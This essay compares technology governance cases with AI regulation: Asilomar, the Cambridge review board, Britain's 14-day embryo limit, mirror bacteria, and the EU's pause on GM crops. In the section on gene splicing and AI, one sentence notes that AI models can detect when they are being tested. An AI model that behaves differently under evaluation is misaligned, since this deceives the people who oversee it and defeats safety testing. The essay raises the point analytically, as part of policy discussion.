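In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the main principle that the greater the estimated risk of an experiment, the stronger its containment should be. They described four levels of containment.

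| Level | Main precautions | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | Copying DNA from animal viruses or unsorted DNA from mammals |
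| High | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria | The most hazardous work with disease-causing organisms |

Researchers were to postpone some experiments even if their laboratory had airlocks. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. The scientists called their risk levels provisional and expected to move experiments to higher or lower levels as they learned more. They also wanted researchers to breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

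The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that each experiment received two ratings. The first, P1 to P4, covered the laboratory and ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. The second, EK1 to EK3, covered the bacteria. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain that was unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 strains had genetic changes that left only about one bacterium in 100 million able to survive outside the lab. For an EK3 rating, researchers also had to confirm that such a strain was safe by feeding it to animals.

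One in 100 million sounds tiny, but a litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria. If someone spilled a litre of an EK2 strain, the expected number of survivors would be:

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 10,000.

Weak bacteria were therefore not enough on their own, and the riskier experiments needed a secure room as well.

The guidelines were not law, but the NIH could enforce them by withdrawing grants. This was a serious threat because the NIH funded the vast majority of the research. Companies that used their own money did not face it.

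### The hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held a hearing on whether to allow the research at all. Harvard wanted to convert a laboratory for P3 work, and some of its own biologists had objected. According to Cambridge Day, a local news site, protesters carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. In *Hypothetical Risk*, MIT's film of the hearings, Vellucci tells Harvard's witnesses to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, including him, did not understand their abbreviations. Nobel laureates spoke on both sides. When councillors asked whether the risk was zero, the scientists answered with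 probabilities, which reassured few people.

At a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and left the city manager, James Sullivan, to choose the members.

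Sullivan explained his choice in a City of Cambridge letter (1976) to the council. He had considered a board of supporters, opponents and neutral members, but thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted he could find any who were undecided. He therefore appointed residents from different parts of the city, including a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None had done biological research. Organisers of citizens' panels on AI have since used a similar approach.

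The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, a much narrower question than whether gene splicing was a good idea. It could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and obtain reports from the universities' safety committees. The members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. In December 1976 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions.

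Vellucci still wanted to extend the moratorium by 90 days. The council extended it by 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. He then proposed a ban, which the council rejected. On 7 February 1977, he and the other eight councillors voted for the board's conditions. The pause in Cambridge had lasted seven months, about as long as the pause between Berg's letter and the Asilomar conference.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, regardless of who funded the work, and added stricter requirements. All P3 experiments had to use bacteria of at least EK2 grade, and experiments too hazardous for that combination were illegal. Laboratories had to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect escaped bacteria in their workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses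 to the city's health commissioner. Each institution's safety committee needed at least one city-approved member from outside the institution.

A new city committee reviewed every proposal and could visit laboratories. The fine for breaking the rules was $200 a day, which was probably a small deterrent to Harvard, but the commissioner could also close the laboratory. If the NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge. This gave residents some protection if the NIH relaxed its rules too soon.

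In November 1980 the council revived the review board to study manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The city later set stricter rules for companies than it had for universities. The genetic engineering company Biogen opened a site in Cambridge in 1983, and 130 biotech companies now hold permits for biological research there. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks the clear rules helped attract companies. He has an obvious reason to think so, and Harvard and MIT would have drawn companies anyway, but the rules did not drive the industry out.

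### How the rules relaxed

Biologists found within a few years that the dangers were much smaller than they had feared. They also learned that species exchange genes in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed. Berg and Singer write that by 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. By then most of the work was unregulated, and good high schools were teaching it.

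Watson and the other sceptics were therefore right about the size of the risk. That does not make the pause a mistake, because the delay was short and the sceptics had little more evidence in 1974 than anyone else. According to Distillations magazine, when an interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

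The guidelines' flexibility mattered at least as much as their strictness. The NIH could amend them without a vote in Congress, where members drafted several bills but passed none. Berg and Singer count the lack of a restrictive national law among the benefits of acting early, and they complain that strict rules in other fields stay in place long after a risk has proved minimal.

### Responsible restraint or keeping outsiders away

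Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, distinguishes three ways of remembering Asilomar (summarised in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Cernea Clark, 2025). Some people see it as a model of ethical self-government. Others think the scientists disrupted their own work for nothing, and still others see an exclusive group trying to avoid outside control.

Good evidence supports the last view. In *Asilomar déjà vu?*, Stevens and Newman (2025) quote David Baltimore, one of the organisers, who in 1974 described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses" that would be too constricting. Stevens and Newman argue that the scientists discussed only whether their methods were safe, not what the methods should be used for. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that self-regulation gave scientists some autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust.

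But Baltimore and his colleagues had also asked the NIH, a government agency, to write guidelines. They were trying to avoid Congress, and preferred an agency that already funded them and relied on scientists' advice. Their choice was self-interested and produced rules that worked.

The Cambridge case weakens the argument that outsiders would have stifled the research. A board of lay residents, with four months and access to both sides, reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar. It added health checks and local inspection, which the scientists might have found a nuisance but could tolerate. But the board did not address the other issues Asilomar had left out, because Sullivan had asked it only about public health.

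### The fiftieth anniversary

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025, including social scientists, artists, Indigenous representatives and many young researchers. They published 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these with the 1975 statement, in which scientists promised to restrict their own work. The NIH could turn that promise into rules, whereas the signers of an entreaty mostly ask someone else to act. Cobb, who took part, is more forgiving because the 1975 meeting had one limited aim that people could settle by a vote, and he regards the entreaties as a start on much larger questions.

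Kosmehl (2025) was more critical of the meeting in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*. She attended for the campaign group Save Our Seeds and heard much discussion of how to win public trust, but very little about why the public might have lost it. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". The discussions again left out human genetic engineering and included little on experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

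Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told Michigan Public that bringing the experts together was right in 1975, because so few people did the work that they could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he no longer thinks researchers alone should decide.

### Mirror bacteria

Some biologists have since called for restraint before anyone has the ability they fear. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for its DNA and left-handed ones for its proteins. A mirror bacterium would be built from their mirror images. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and existing antibiotics might not work on it. In December 2024 dozens of scientists published a warning against creating such an organism. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* calls on scientists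 and policymakers to put safeguards in place.

Not every immunologist is convinced. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that one sceptic, Perrin, thought the warning gave too little attention to how the immune system might respond and to the many drugs doctors could try. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist and co-author of the warning, replied that an escape could devastate the whole world.

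Nobody has built a mirror bacterium. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that building one would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards one. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to build one was growing, since laboratories had already made several mirror parts, including enzymes. Nautilus' *What to Know About Mirror Life* reports that some researchers who had considered making mirror organisms have stopped, but this restraint is voluntary, as it was in 1974.

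Holding off on making mirror bacteria should sacrifice little for now. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* argues that a complete mirror organism has no practical use, though *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) identifies possible uses, such as more stable medicines and long-term data storage. Individual mirror molecules are already promising as drugs because they last longer in the body. The same enzymes could help make a medicine or a mirror bacterium, so it is hard to decide where research should stop.

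Regulators could also relax the rules for recombinant DNA because scientists tested weakened organisms in sealed rooms and found them harmless. To test a mirror bacterium in the same way, scientists would first have to make one.

### Comparing gene splicing with AI

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, used the same place and name for its 23 Asilomar AI Principles. One of them, Capability Caution, is advice about forecasting, that people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". It does not forbid anything, whereas Berg and his co-signers had named the experiments they would not do, so a colleague could tell whether they kept their word. The experts Conn (2017) interviewed in *How Smart Can AI Get?* mostly agreed with the principle, but for incompatible reasons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer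 scientist, wanted people to prepare for the worst case, while Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM, did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be".

Only a few laboratories could splice genes in 1975, and only a few companies can build a frontier AI model today. But most of the American laboratories depended on one public funder, which could cut off their money, while AI companies get money from investors and customers, who usually want faster progress. If a company publishes a model's weights, more people can immediately modify it.

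Commercial stakes are far higher for AI than they were for gene splicing, which had a patent application in 1975 but no products. Products began to arrive steadily only in the mid-1980s. Cobb concludes that a technology should be debated before it becomes a commercial reality, and that it is already too late to do much about AI. Cambridge is a partial counterexample, since biotech companies came despite the strict rules it imposed on them, but it imposed those rules before the industry had grown large there.

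Gene splicing and AI differ most in how easily containment can be checked. Showing that fewer than one in 100 million bacteria survive takes about 300 million trials without a survivor. Less than a millilitre of dense culture holds that many bacteria, so a biologist could run the test on a laboratory bench. Some AI companies' safety frameworks copy the idea of graded containment, but each trial of a model is a separate run, and models can detect that they are being tested. Weakened bacteria were also as useful as healthy ones for most research, whereas a company that weakens its model, or cuts it off from the internet and its customers' files, removes much of what those customers pay for.

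## How Britain set a 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1990 the British Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Researchers could then manage about seven days, and they did not come close to 14 until 2016. Parliament had therefore banned an experiment that nobody could do, whereas the biologists at Asilomar restricted experiments they could already do. The limit is still in force, although the authority that enforces it has asked Parliament for a longer one.

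### The Warnock Committee

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means joining egg and sperm in a laboratory dish. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978. The treatment often leaves embryos that doctors do not transfer to a woman, and British law had never had to deal with embryos outside the body. In July 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock* describes her as a moral philosopher and former headmistress.

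The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) lists 16 members. Six were doctors, but only one member ran a laboratory that studied how mammals develop. The others included a theologian, a judge, a solicitor, two social workers and the vice-president of an advice service for immigrants. By contrast, most participants at Asilomar worked in the field they were regulating.

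Three members, the two social workers and a neurologist, opposed all research on human embryos. Four others, the judge, the theologian, a family doctor and the chairman of a Welsh health authority, accepted research on spare embryos but opposed creating embryos for research. They thought it wrong to create an embryo while denying it any chance of life. Other members replied that a spare embryo in a laboratory had no chance of life either, and that nobody could study fertilisation without creating some embryos. Thirteen of the 16 members supported some research, but only nine backed the full recommendation.

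Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, argued that a unanimous committee would have been unrepresentative. The philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells had suggested giving such questions to ethical experts, people trained in logic and moral theory. Warnock answered that there are no moral experts, and that nobody abandons a belief about birth or death because an expert tells them to. She wanted a law that people could consent to even if some thought it too lax and others too strict.

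### Why day 14

A fertilised egg divides for several days, starts to attach to the womb on about day 6, and finishes attaching by day 11 to 13. On day 14 or 15, cells heap up at one end of a flat disc and form the primitive streak, the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper. Occasionally two streaks form in one disc, which can produce identical twins. Twins cannot form after this stage, so until then an embryo might still become two people. The committee took the streak as the beginning of an individual's development and chose a limit just before it.

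Other limits had supporters too.

| Days after fertilisation | Stage of development | Who favoured a limit there |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attachment to the womb begins | Some groups that gave evidence |
| 11 to 13 | Attachment ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | Just before the primitive streak | British Medical Association |
| 17 | The nervous system starts to form | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
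| 22 to 23, less a few days for safety | The tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord begins to close | People who thought that only pain mattered |

The committee conceded that biology did not settle where to set the limit, because development is continuous and every stage depends on the one before. It still thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The primitive streak was a reasonable basis for stopping at about two weeks, but there was also a reasonable case for day 12, based on attachment to the womb, or day 20, based on pain.

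Warnock argued against using pain as the test, because a scientist could then anaesthetise an embryo and keep it alive for weeks, which nobody would tolerate. The committee also declined to say when life or personhood begins. Warnock argued that the answers to these seemingly factual questions depend on how people think they ought to treat an embryo. She described the choice of 14 days as "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive", and perhaps sentimental.

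Warnock thought the law had to be "definite and unambiguous" even if moral opinion stayed confused, so a clear line mattered more than the exact day. A voting age of 18 works in much the same way. People's judgment doesn't suddenly improve on their eighteenth birthday, but officials can check a date of birth, and people who would have preferred 16 or 21 can follow the same rule.

### How the licensing authority works

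The government published the report on 18 July 1984, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. Critics soon criticized its reasoning. In Hansard's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*, the Marquess of Reading objected that the committee had denied embryos the status of persons without defining a person. Parliament did not pass the Act until 1990. Under it, researchers must stop research on an embryo when the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first, and time in the freezer does not count toward the 14 days.

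The Act also set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. The Warnock Committee had wanted a lay chair and many lay members, so that the public would not suspect scientists of running it. The Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from the chair and limits them to fewer than half of the other seats. Ruth Deech, a former chair with no school qualification in biology, told the House of Lords that her colleagues had included a bishop, a rabbi and an actress (Hansard, 2026).

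The committee had also sketched the licensing procedure, and the Act closely follows its outline, according to the authority's chief executive, Thompson, in *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*. In outline it works like this:

1. The researcher gets approval from an ethics committee at their own institution, and academic referees review the project.
2. The researcher applies to the HFEA, explaining the purpose of the work, how many embryos it needs, where they will come from, how long they will be kept alive and why nothing else will do.
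3. A licence committee decides. A licence covers one project and names a person who is responsible for it.
4. People who donate embryos consent to their use in that project.
5. Inspectors visit the laboratory and check its records, which must account for every embryo.

The HFEA can suspend or withdraw a licence but cannot impose a fine, as HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026) explains. It cannot license work beyond the limit. Keeping an embryo past day 14 is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

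Other parts of the system depend much more on judgement. Robert Winston, a fertility specialist, told the Lords that inspectors called his laboratory the best they had visited, then gave it a terrible review a year later although nothing had changed. He blamed jealous inspectors and said that his closest colleague gave up embryo research as a result. This is one side of the story, but inspectors are far more likely to disagree about a laboratory's quality than about whether 14 days have passed.

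### What changed when laboratories reached the limit

In 2016 two research groups, one in Britain and one in the United States, kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, according to Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* They could have continued, but had to destroy the embryos because of the limit. This was the first time the limit had stopped work that scientists were able to do.

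Scientists especially want to study days 14 to 28, which they call the black box. During this period the spinal cord and several organs begin to form, and many birth defects arise. Researchers can study later stages using tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or an abortion, but they have little tissue from before day 28.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own 14-day rule in 2021. Bristows' *Human embryo research* notes that the society also called for public discussion before governments changed their laws. The HFEA was more hesitant. In 2022, its report *The regulation of scientific developments part 2* described the limit as a social agreement about what was acceptable, praised its clarity, and questioned whether deciding project by project would be practical.

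In November 2024 the HFEA nevertheless recommended combining the two. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that under the proposal, Parliament would set a maximum of 28 days, and researchers would apply case by case to go past 14. Thompson added that researchers should keep each embryo only as long as needed to answer their question.

The reasoning behind day 28 differs from that behind day 14. The Warnock Committee asked when an embryo starts to become an individual. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, suggested basing a new limit on the period when embryos are crucial for research because other tissue is very hard to get, which is the first four or five weeks. This is a sensible way to avoid using embryos needlessly, but it ties the limit to what scientists need. If they one day found five-week-old embryos more useful than donated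 tissue, the same argument would support another extension.

### The position in December 2026

On 8 December the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an influential independent body, proposed going slightly further. Its *Policy options for the future of the 14-day rule* (2026) recommends a maximum of 30 days. A researcher who wanted to study embryos past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for the project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence.

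The two additional days give researchers a better chance of seeing the neural tube, the future brain and spinal cord, finish closing, according to the journalist 许 (2026) in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The council's working group also considered 56 days, by which time most of the main organs have formed, but found less public support for it.

The council had helped to organise a large public consultation. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes discussions with 129 people from 21 groups, including people researchers often overlook. It also describes a citizens' summit of about 100 people who broadly reflected the British population. The summit met six times in February and March 2026 and heard from specialists in science, law, ethics and faith. The organisers did not ask participants to vote on the options. Most participants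 wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to put it, much as the Warnock Committee's witnesses had.

Some people don't think useful research justifies an extension. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had children after IVF, told the Lords that the limit should stay at 14 days because an embryo's individuality matters to its moral status. Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Arizona State University, accepts that longer experiments would probably teach scientists a lot. But he points out that society would not let a researcher destroy groups of neurons in a living volunteer's brain, even if the volunteer consented and the results were valuable.

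Parliament has not acted on any of these proposals. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government had no time to reform the Act in the current parliamentary session. Ministers have changed other parts of the law through regulations, which are quicker to pass than an Act. In 2015, regulations made it legal to alter an embryo so that the child would not inherit a serious disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Deech suggested allowing ministers to extend the 14-day limit by regulation too. That would make it easier to correct the limit if it is wrong, but also easier to extend it whenever scientists pressed for more time.

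### Embryo models

Scientists can now grow structures that resemble early embryos from stem cells, without fertilising an egg. These embryo models could help researchers study miscarriage and test whether medicines are safe in pregnancy. The Act does not explicitly regulate them, and Thompson calls its definition of an embryo vague and arguably inadequate. Counting days would also not work well for the models, because they do not start at fertilisation and their age may differ from that of the embryo they resemble.

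In 2024 Cambridge Reproduction, a research network, and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity, published a voluntary code of practice for this work. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports the code but doubts it will be enough if the models become more like embryos, especially if they could one day feel pain. The council does not want Parliament simply to classify them as embryos, because a similar interpretation of the law in Australia effectively halted the research there.

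The council proposed three changes to the Act instead. Parliament would declare embryo models legally distinct from embryos, ban implanting a model in a person or an animal for reproduction, and let regulators test new rules on a small scale. In July 2025 a minister said the government had made no formal assessment of how to regulate the models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025).

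Parliament tried to anticipate a different technique in 2008, when it spent a good deal of time on embryos that combine human and animal material. Thompson says this research has since turned out to be a dead end. The Act needs another amendment to cover the technique that emerged instead.

### Public trust or a cheap promise

The limit's supporters can point to its more than three decades of stability. In 2005 a House of Commons committee reviewed the law and called the Warnock approach "the most ethically sound and pragmatic solution", as Times Higher Education's *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies* (2005) records. Many other countries adopted the same limit. According to 许, Sarah Devaney, who chaired the Nuffield working group, says it has contributed hugely to public trust. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem-cell biologist who wants the limit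 extended, still considers the Act extremely valuable for responsible research.

It is hard to tell how much of that trust came from the 14-day limit and how much from licences, inspections and successful IVF treatment. But the participants in 2026 had heard the scientific case for extending the limit, and most of them still wanted a fixed one. They seem to have valued having a limit for its own sake, as Warnock expected.

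Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, suspects that the limit was only ever a symbol of what the public would accept. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she notes that it hardly restricted anyone when Parliament adopted it, and that scientists started asking for an extension once they could use one. Lancaster University's *Double time limit for embryo research* reports that two other ethicists, John Appleby and Annelien Bredenoord, see no compelling moral argument against doubling the limit in countries that already allow embryo research.

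Smajdor is right about the first 26 years, when the limit hardly restricted researchers. The decade since 2016 is a better test, because British laboratories have had to destroy embryos that they could have gone on studying, and the limit has held. A symbolic limit can become a real restriction if Parliament has already written it into criminal law, and that law was probably easier to pass while no laboratory had work to lose.

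Smajdor also objects that the public learned about the benefits of longer embryo research from scientists, who have the most to gain from it. She says scientists' early promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now seem exaggerated. People deciding about AI have a similar problem, because they get much of their information about its benefits and dangers from the companies that sell it.

### Counting days and measuring capability

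A fixed ceiling on AI would have to rest on something that people can measure as reliably as days. An embryo's age is a good guide to its development because embryos go through the same stages in the same order at nearly the same speed. People who disagree about an embryo's moral status can still tell whether it has reached 14 days.

AI capability has no unit comparable to the days of an embryo's development. A model may be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at planning, and it may do much better when given new tools or more time to work. METR's task-length measure is probably the closest equivalent, but Mythos Preview is already near the top of that measure's range. Regulators can count training compute instead, but compute is a less reliable guide to a model's capability than age is to an embryo's development.

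Embryo models show how even a good measure can fail. The 14-day limit was clear when every embryo came from fertilisation, but it became much less clear once scientists found another way to make something similar. AI developers find new methods far more often than embryologists do, so a limit on one method could become outdated within a few years.

Lawmakers could still copy Britain's timing and forbid an ability before any company has it, while no product or revenue depends on it. They would have to describe the ability precisely enough for a court to recognise it, and give developers a way to know when to stop. Embryologists can count the days, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training.

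## How European governments blocked genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. The methods grew out of the gene splicing that biologists debated at Asilomar. American farmers took up the crops quickly after 1996. In the European Union, official scientific committees found several GM crops as safe as ordinary ones, but governments stopped approving new ones for about five years from the late 1990s, and European farmers still grow very few.

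### Regulating the product or the process

In 1986 the US government decided to regulate GM organisms under its existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests. It intended to judge the finished product rather than the method used to make it. In practice the method still mattered, because the Department of Agriculture mainly reviewed crops whose developers had used DNA from a plant pest.

Under the European rules of 1990, anyone who wanted to release a GM organism needed a risk assessment and official approval, because the technique used to make it was new. Skogstad (2011) notes in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* that the EU later defended its policies on the same ground, arguing that GM organisms could not be considered equivalent to their ordinary counterparts.

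Suppose two varieties of oilseed rape both survive a weedkiller, one through conventional breeding and one through genetic modification. A farmer can spray either field and kill every weed, which removes food for many insects and birds. Devos, Reheul and colleagues (2006), in *The interplay between societal concerns and the regulatory frame on GM crops*, point out that European regulators would assess the GM variety but probably not the conventional one. A rule based on how a plant was made is easy to apply, since the company knows how it made the plant, but it can miss the same harm from a plant made another way.

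### How approvals stopped without a ban

The first GM food in British shops, a tomato paste, went on sale in February 1996 with little opposition. A month later, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, British ministers admitted that "mad cow disease" (BSE) had probably spread to humans. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) calls BSE a turning point in how the British viewed official science. Later in 1996, ships brought American soya to Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not choose between them. Campaigners blockaded shipments, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. In 1999 dioxin, a toxic chemical, turned up in Belgian chicken and eggs. The BSE and dioxin scandals were unrelated to genetic modification, but they gave people good reason to doubt officials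 who said food was safe.

The EU approved 18 GM products between October 1991 and October 1998, according to FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005). In June 1999 its environment ministers met for 20 hours to revise the rules. France wanted a formal moratorium, but Britain objected that it would be illegal, The Independent reported. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg then declared that they would have new approvals suspended until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together the five had 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to block a decision. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result a de facto moratorium but added that "legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999).

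If a blocking minority kept ministers from deciding, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve a crop itself, but it did not push the applications through. Between 1998 and 2001 the number of European field trials fell by 76%, and many companies moved their research elsewhere. The EU meanwhile rewrote its rules to require labels, tracing and monitoring after approval. The pause ended in May 2004, when the EU approved a GM sweet maize as food.

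Several governments still banned crops that the EU had already approved. Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the EU's top scientific committee had found no new evidence for Austria's ban on two types of maize. In June 2005 the Commission proposed lifting national restrictions on eight products, and governments voted against all the proposals, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005). The European Food Safety Authority repeatedly confirmed the safety of MON810, a maize that makes its own insecticide, but *Growing National Bans on GMO Corn* records that most governments kept voting to leave the bans in place.

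Some of this was politics, but the two sides also used different baselines. EU assessors accepted a GM crop if its effects stayed within the range of conventional farming, which already harms wildlife. Austria wanted to compare the crop's effects with those of organic farming. The assessors could not choose the baseline on scientific grounds alone, and the same is true when assessing marginal risk in AI.

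### Britain asks the public

In 2003 the British government held a national debate, GM Nation?, on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. It ran for six weeks in June and July, alongside separate reviews of the science and the economics. Rowe and colleagues, its official evaluators, describe how it worked. The organisers first held nine workshops, eight of them with people who had not been active on the subject, so that ordinary people's questions would shape the agenda. Anyone could then attend one of six national meetings, about 40 regional ones or some 600 local ones, and about 20,000 people did. As a check, the organisers also recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population, who met in ten groups, spent two weeks researching the subject on their own, and met again.

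*Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), a collection of results and reactions from the campaign site GMWatch, includes the official analysis of the 36,557 questionnaires the public returned. About 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, 18% would accept them only if there were no risk of cross-contamination, and 2% would accept them in any circumstances. Only 8% were happy to eat GM food.

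The biotechnology industry replied, correctly, that people who go to meetings about GM crops are not typical. Just after the debate, the polling company MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people. MORI's *GM Food* shows that 36% opposed GM food, 13% were in favour and 39% were neither. The two groups differed most on the possible benefits. Only 13% of the people who returned a questionnaire agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries, compared with 56% in the survey. They were much closer on the risks, with 93% of questionnaire respondents and 85% of survey respondents saying that too little was known about the long-term effects on health.

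Self-selection therefore exaggerated the outright hostility, but opponents still outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one in the representative sample. Only 19% were confident that the government regulated GM food adequately. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the 77 recruits grew more convinced of the medical benefits as they learned more, but also more worried about the risks. They preferred delay to permanent refusal.

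Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had little influence on policy. The government relied more on its own field trials. In those trials, GM beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds and insects than ordinary crops did, while GM maize left more. In March 2004 the government approved the maize in principle, with conditions. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

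### The trade ruling and the opt-out

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU denied that there had been any moratorium. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that one had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused "undue delay" to 24 of the 27 products in dispute, according to the WTO (2006). The panel also ruled against the national bans because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

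The ruling was narrow. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, an analysis by the legal scholar Sungjoon Cho, explains that the panel did not decide whether GM products are safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal. It also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle, which the EU had invoked, is a general principle of international law. A country could still require a slow and demanding assessment, as long as it eventually reached a decision.

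In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make every country accept the same crops. A new directive let member states ban farmers from growing an approved crop for reasons other than environmental risk, such as land use or the effect on local farming. Nineteen of the 28 demanded a ban on growing MON810 maize in all or part of their territory, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* notes that this did not change what farmers grew, because none of the five countries that grew GM maize opted out.

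Supporters had hoped that governments with an opt-out would let others grow GM crops. But Greens/EFA's *GMO cultivation* (2017) reported that two new types of GM maize failed to win even a simple majority in January 2017. Some governments evidently objected to the crops being grown anywhere in Europe, or did not want to tell their voters that they had supported the crops.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

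The precautionary principle is a rule for acting on a possible danger before science has established it. Devos and colleagues quote the philosopher Per Sandin's general version: if there is a threat, which is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. Versions differ in how serious the threat must be, how much evidence is needed and what action must follow.

The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments should not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This permits early action and leaves room to weigh its costs.

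In June 1999, seven European governments adopted a strong version of the precautionary principle, while five others issued a separate declaration. *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (eu.dk, 1999) reproduces both texts. The seven promised not to authorise any GM product until someone had shown that it harms neither people's health nor the environment. That puts the whole burden of proof on the applicant, and no experiment can prove that a crop will never do any harm.

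The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Under it, a regulator cannot approve a maize that makes its own insecticide, because nobody can prove the maize harmless. But refusing it may leave farmers spraying insecticide, which nobody can prove harmless either. Sunstein argued that people find the principle clear only because they overlook some risks, often the familiar or natural ones. European law is similarly selective. Devos and colleagues report that one significant harm to the environment could stop an application, whatever environmental benefits the crop offered.

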